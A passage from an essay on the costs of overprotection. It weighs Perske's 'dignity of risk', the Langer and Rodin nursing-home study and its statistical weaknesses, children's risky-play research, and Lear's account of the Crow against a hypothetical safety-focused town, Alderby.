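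In Stockholm Perske found clubs that disabled young people could fully join only after learning to travel to the city centre alone. After an outing to an unfamiliar district, the leaders expected them to find their own way home, asking strangers if necessary. In a workshop in Örebro, deaf men with intellectual disabilities ran heavy lathes. Their foreman couldn't rely on them to hear a machine about to break, so he taught them to watch for it. Perske concluded that "there can be a dehumanizing indignity in safety".

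He argues that overprotection keeps people from developing, damages their sense of their own dignity, and lowers them in the eyes of everyone else. He illustrates the last effect with the story of a ten-year-old boy who got lost in freezing woods near an American institution. Two teenage residents, Ray and Elmer, had to wait for permission to join the search, and then found him. The staff realised only afterwards that they had 75 other teenagers who could have helped.

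Some of these effects are easier to measure than others. An institution can record whether somebody has learned to take the bus, and it can ask people whether they feel respected. But Perske also seems to think that treating a capable adult as incapable insults him, whatever the effect on him. If so, a resident could be wronged without being harmed, and he would be entitled to better treatment even if he didn't mind.

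The argument about insult doesn't transfer easily to Alderby. Perske wanted disabled people to have their fair share of the risks everyone else took, and he objected to special fire escapes and wiring in a house where a member of staff could have lived without them. The harbour railing is for everybody, so it doesn't mark anyone as less competent. Residents might feel that the council treats them all like children, but that is a complaint about how adults should be governed, and nobody is worse off than their neighbours.

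Perske's evidence is also one-sided, because he looked for good examples and gives no figures for injuries. If Ray and Elmer had frozen to death, their story would not have appeared in an article like his. His idea has still been influential. The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* treats the right to be in risky situations as a foundation of the movement for self-determination among disabled people. Others have since applied his idea to old people in care homes, where a manager may have to choose between letting a frail woman walk to the shops and keeping her from falling.

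### Two floors of a nursing home

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin tested part of this idea on nursing-home residents in *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that some were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make, and that this could be reversed.

The World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* describes the design of an experiment in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. The researchers picked two floors because their residents were similar, then randomly assigned each floor a treatment. The home's administrator held a meeting on each floor. On one, she stressed that residents were responsible for themselves, and they could choose a plant to look after and decide when to go to a film night. On the other, she stressed the staff's responsibility for residents, who were also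 given plants but were told that nurses would water them.

Langer and Rodin reported that after three weeks, 93% of the residents given more control had improved overall, while 71% of the others had become more debilitated. Eighteen months later they reported a difference in deaths, which made the study famous. SUE Behavioural Design, a consultancy, gives the death rates as 15% in the first group and 30% in the second.

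The results are much less secure than their fame suggests. The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants* puts the number of residents at 91. If the two groups were about the same size, death rates of 15% and 30% would mean roughly 7 and 13 deaths. Even if the researchers had assigned each resident individually, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. They assigned whole floors, so a kinder nurse or a bad winter cold on one floor could also have affected the death rates. The World Database of Happiness lists only 45 respondents, with 51% not responding.

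The mortality result also contained a mistake. The McKnight's article *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?* quotes an erratum in which the researchers corrected a calculation and described the outcome as "only marginally significant". It also reports criticisms by the psychologist James Coyne, who compares the study with other flashy but flimsy experiments of its time. The result is too weak to justify telling care-home managers that houseplants save lives.

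The more modest claim, that residents were happier and more alert when they had some control, is plausible, though this experiment is only weak support for it. But people can have control without danger, as they do when they look after a pot plant. If these residents lacked decisions, a very safe home could give them more without becoming less safe. Alderby, for example, could let residents plan the concerts that it currently fills with paid guests. This wouldn't help someone who wants to make dangerous decisions, such as whether to jump into a quarry.

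### Children's play

Risk itself is easier to study in children, who look for it when adults let them. Researchers define "risky play" as exciting play in which a child could get hurt, such as climbing high, going fast, play-fighting or exploring out of sight of adults. Some psychologists think children learn to judge danger and manage fear by playing this way.

Mariana Brussoni and colleagues reviewed 21 papers for *What Is the Relationship between Risky Outdoor Play and Health in Children?* (2015). They found mostly positive effects, above all on physical activity but also on social behaviour. They called for better studies because much of the evidence was weak. For example, children who climb more trees may have been more confident to begin with, and parents who allow it may differ from other parents in many ways.

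A randomised trial in New Zealand avoided that problem. In *Change of School Playground Environment on Bullying* (2017), Victoria Farmer and colleagues reported on 840 children at sixteen primary schools. Eight of the schools relaxed their rules, allowed more rough play and put out loose objects such as old tyres, while the rest changed nothing. Two years later, children at the changed schools were more likely to say that others had pushed or shoved them, but less likely to tell a teacher about it, and more likely to say that they were happy at school.

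If these schools had kept a dashboard like Alderby's, they might have counted the pushing as a harm and the drop in reports to teachers as a success. Children may have told teachers less often because they could sort things out themselves, or because they thought no one would help. The children were happier, which makes the first explanation more likely. Iris has rarely had to end a quarrel without a mediator, and she might have learned how in one of those playgrounds.

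The Canadian Paediatric Society took account of such evidence in its January 2024 guidance, *Healthy Childhood Development through Outdoor Risky Play*. It recommends making play "as safe as necessary" instead of as safe as possible. It distinguishes a risk, which a child can see and decide whether to take, from a hazard, which the child can't recognise or manage. It doesn't ask parents to give up precautions known to work, such as bicycle helmets.

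Alderby's quarry contained both. A fourteen-year-old can see how high a ledge is and climb down if she loses her nerve, but she can't see a rock under the water or know how her body will react to the cold. By the society's standard, the council was right to worry about the rocks and the cold, but it could have built high ledges over deep, warm water. Such a pool wouldn't be quite the same, as the old divers would surely say, but it would restore much of what the heated pool lacks, with far fewer deaths than at the quarry.

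A council can measure all the benefits found in these studies, including exercise, friendships and happiness at school. A council that considered long-term effects could therefore allow more risk while still aiming to reduce harm. The studies didn't test whether daring is good for a child apart from these benefits, and no playground trial could test that.

### After the buffalo went away

The philosopher Jonathan Lear describes a far more serious loss in *Radical Hope* (2006). Plenty Coups was the last great traditional chief of the Crow, a people of the northern plains of North America. Late in life he told his story to the writer Frank Linderman, but wouldn't say much about the years after the Crow moved to a reservation. He explained that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened".

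Things did happen. Plenty Coups farmed, went to Washington and defended his people's land. The obvious reading is that the Crow were too heartbroken for any of it to matter. Lear suggests the words might also be true in a more literal sense, though he doesn't claim to know what Plenty Coups meant.

His argument depends on what a Crow warrior's actions meant. A warrior could plant his coup-stick in the ground in battle to mark a place from which he would not retreat. He could also win honour by striking an armed enemy with it and getting away. After the government ended fighting between tribes, a man could still push a stick into the earth, but he was no longer holding his ground against anyone. Even cooking dinner had once helped prepare people for hunting and war. On Lear's reading, the Crow lost the concepts by which they had understood an action as brave, shameful or worth telling a story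 about, and "nothing happened" in the sense that nothing people did counted as an event any longer.

This differs from an adaptive preference, because the Crow had not simply come to want less. A young man might have wanted very much to be a great warrior, but nothing he could do would still count as becoming one.

The Crow also suffered enormous measurable harm. Epidemics killed many of them. Hunters wiped out the buffalo they lived on, and people went hungry. The United States recognised more than thirty million acres as Crow land in 1851, cut this to about eight million in 1868 and later took much of the rest. Officials suppressed Crow ceremonies and sent children to boarding schools. The Crow are therefore not an example of a safe society, and it would be grotesque to treat what happened to them as a sacrifice made for safety. Nobody can tell how much of Plenty Coups's grief came from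 losing a way of understanding life, and how much from hunger, bereavement and conquest.

The case suggests a kind of loss that the other examples leave out. Suppose teenagers in Alderby used to admire whoever was first to jump from the top ledge each summer, and gave her a title. Iris could jump from a higher board at the heated pool, but she couldn't win that title. This would be a tiny loss in Alderby, because teenagers can invent a new contest in an afternoon, but the Crow had lost nearly everything that such contests were about.

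Even this loss left evidence. Plenty Coups spoke of it, and Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand. People who have lived before and after such a change can describe it if someone asks them in time. Plenty Coups also thought his people could go on. When he was a boy, the elders took one of his dreams to mean that the buffalo would disappear and that the Crow would survive by listening and learning as the chickadee does. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, meaning hope for a good life that one doesn't yet have the concepts to describe.

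### Which reports to believe

Visitors and residents notice different things. James felt the flatness of Chautauqua at once because he was used to something else, but he knew almost nothing about its people's private lives. The residents knew those, but may have been too used to the place to notice its flatness. Neither is automatically right when they disagree. Wyckoff was better placed than most to judge, since he did the work himself and had known another kind of life, although he too could leave whenever he liked.

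Readers also see only the reports that somebody thought worth writing. Suppose 100 writers visit a town like Alderby, and 90 enjoy it while ten are bored. Contentment makes a poor subject, so only one of the 90 writes about the visit, while five of the bored writers do. Readers will find five complaints and one tribute, though nine out of ten visitors liked the town. Charities and councils create the opposite bias when they publish their success stories, and Perske's article probably has some of it.

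The nursing home and the playgrounds are better evidence than any traveller's lecture because researchers compared people living under different rules. In both places, critics suspected that protection caused some loss, and researchers who looked for it could measure it, at least roughly. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks Alderby should improve its surveys, but it doesn't rule out other losses.

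Alderby has no second town to compare itself with, but it has several playgrounds, so it could at least copy the New Zealand trial. The council could pick half the playgrounds at random, put back their high climbing frames and withdraw the mediators. After two years it could count the broken arms and ask the children in both groups what they had done that summer.
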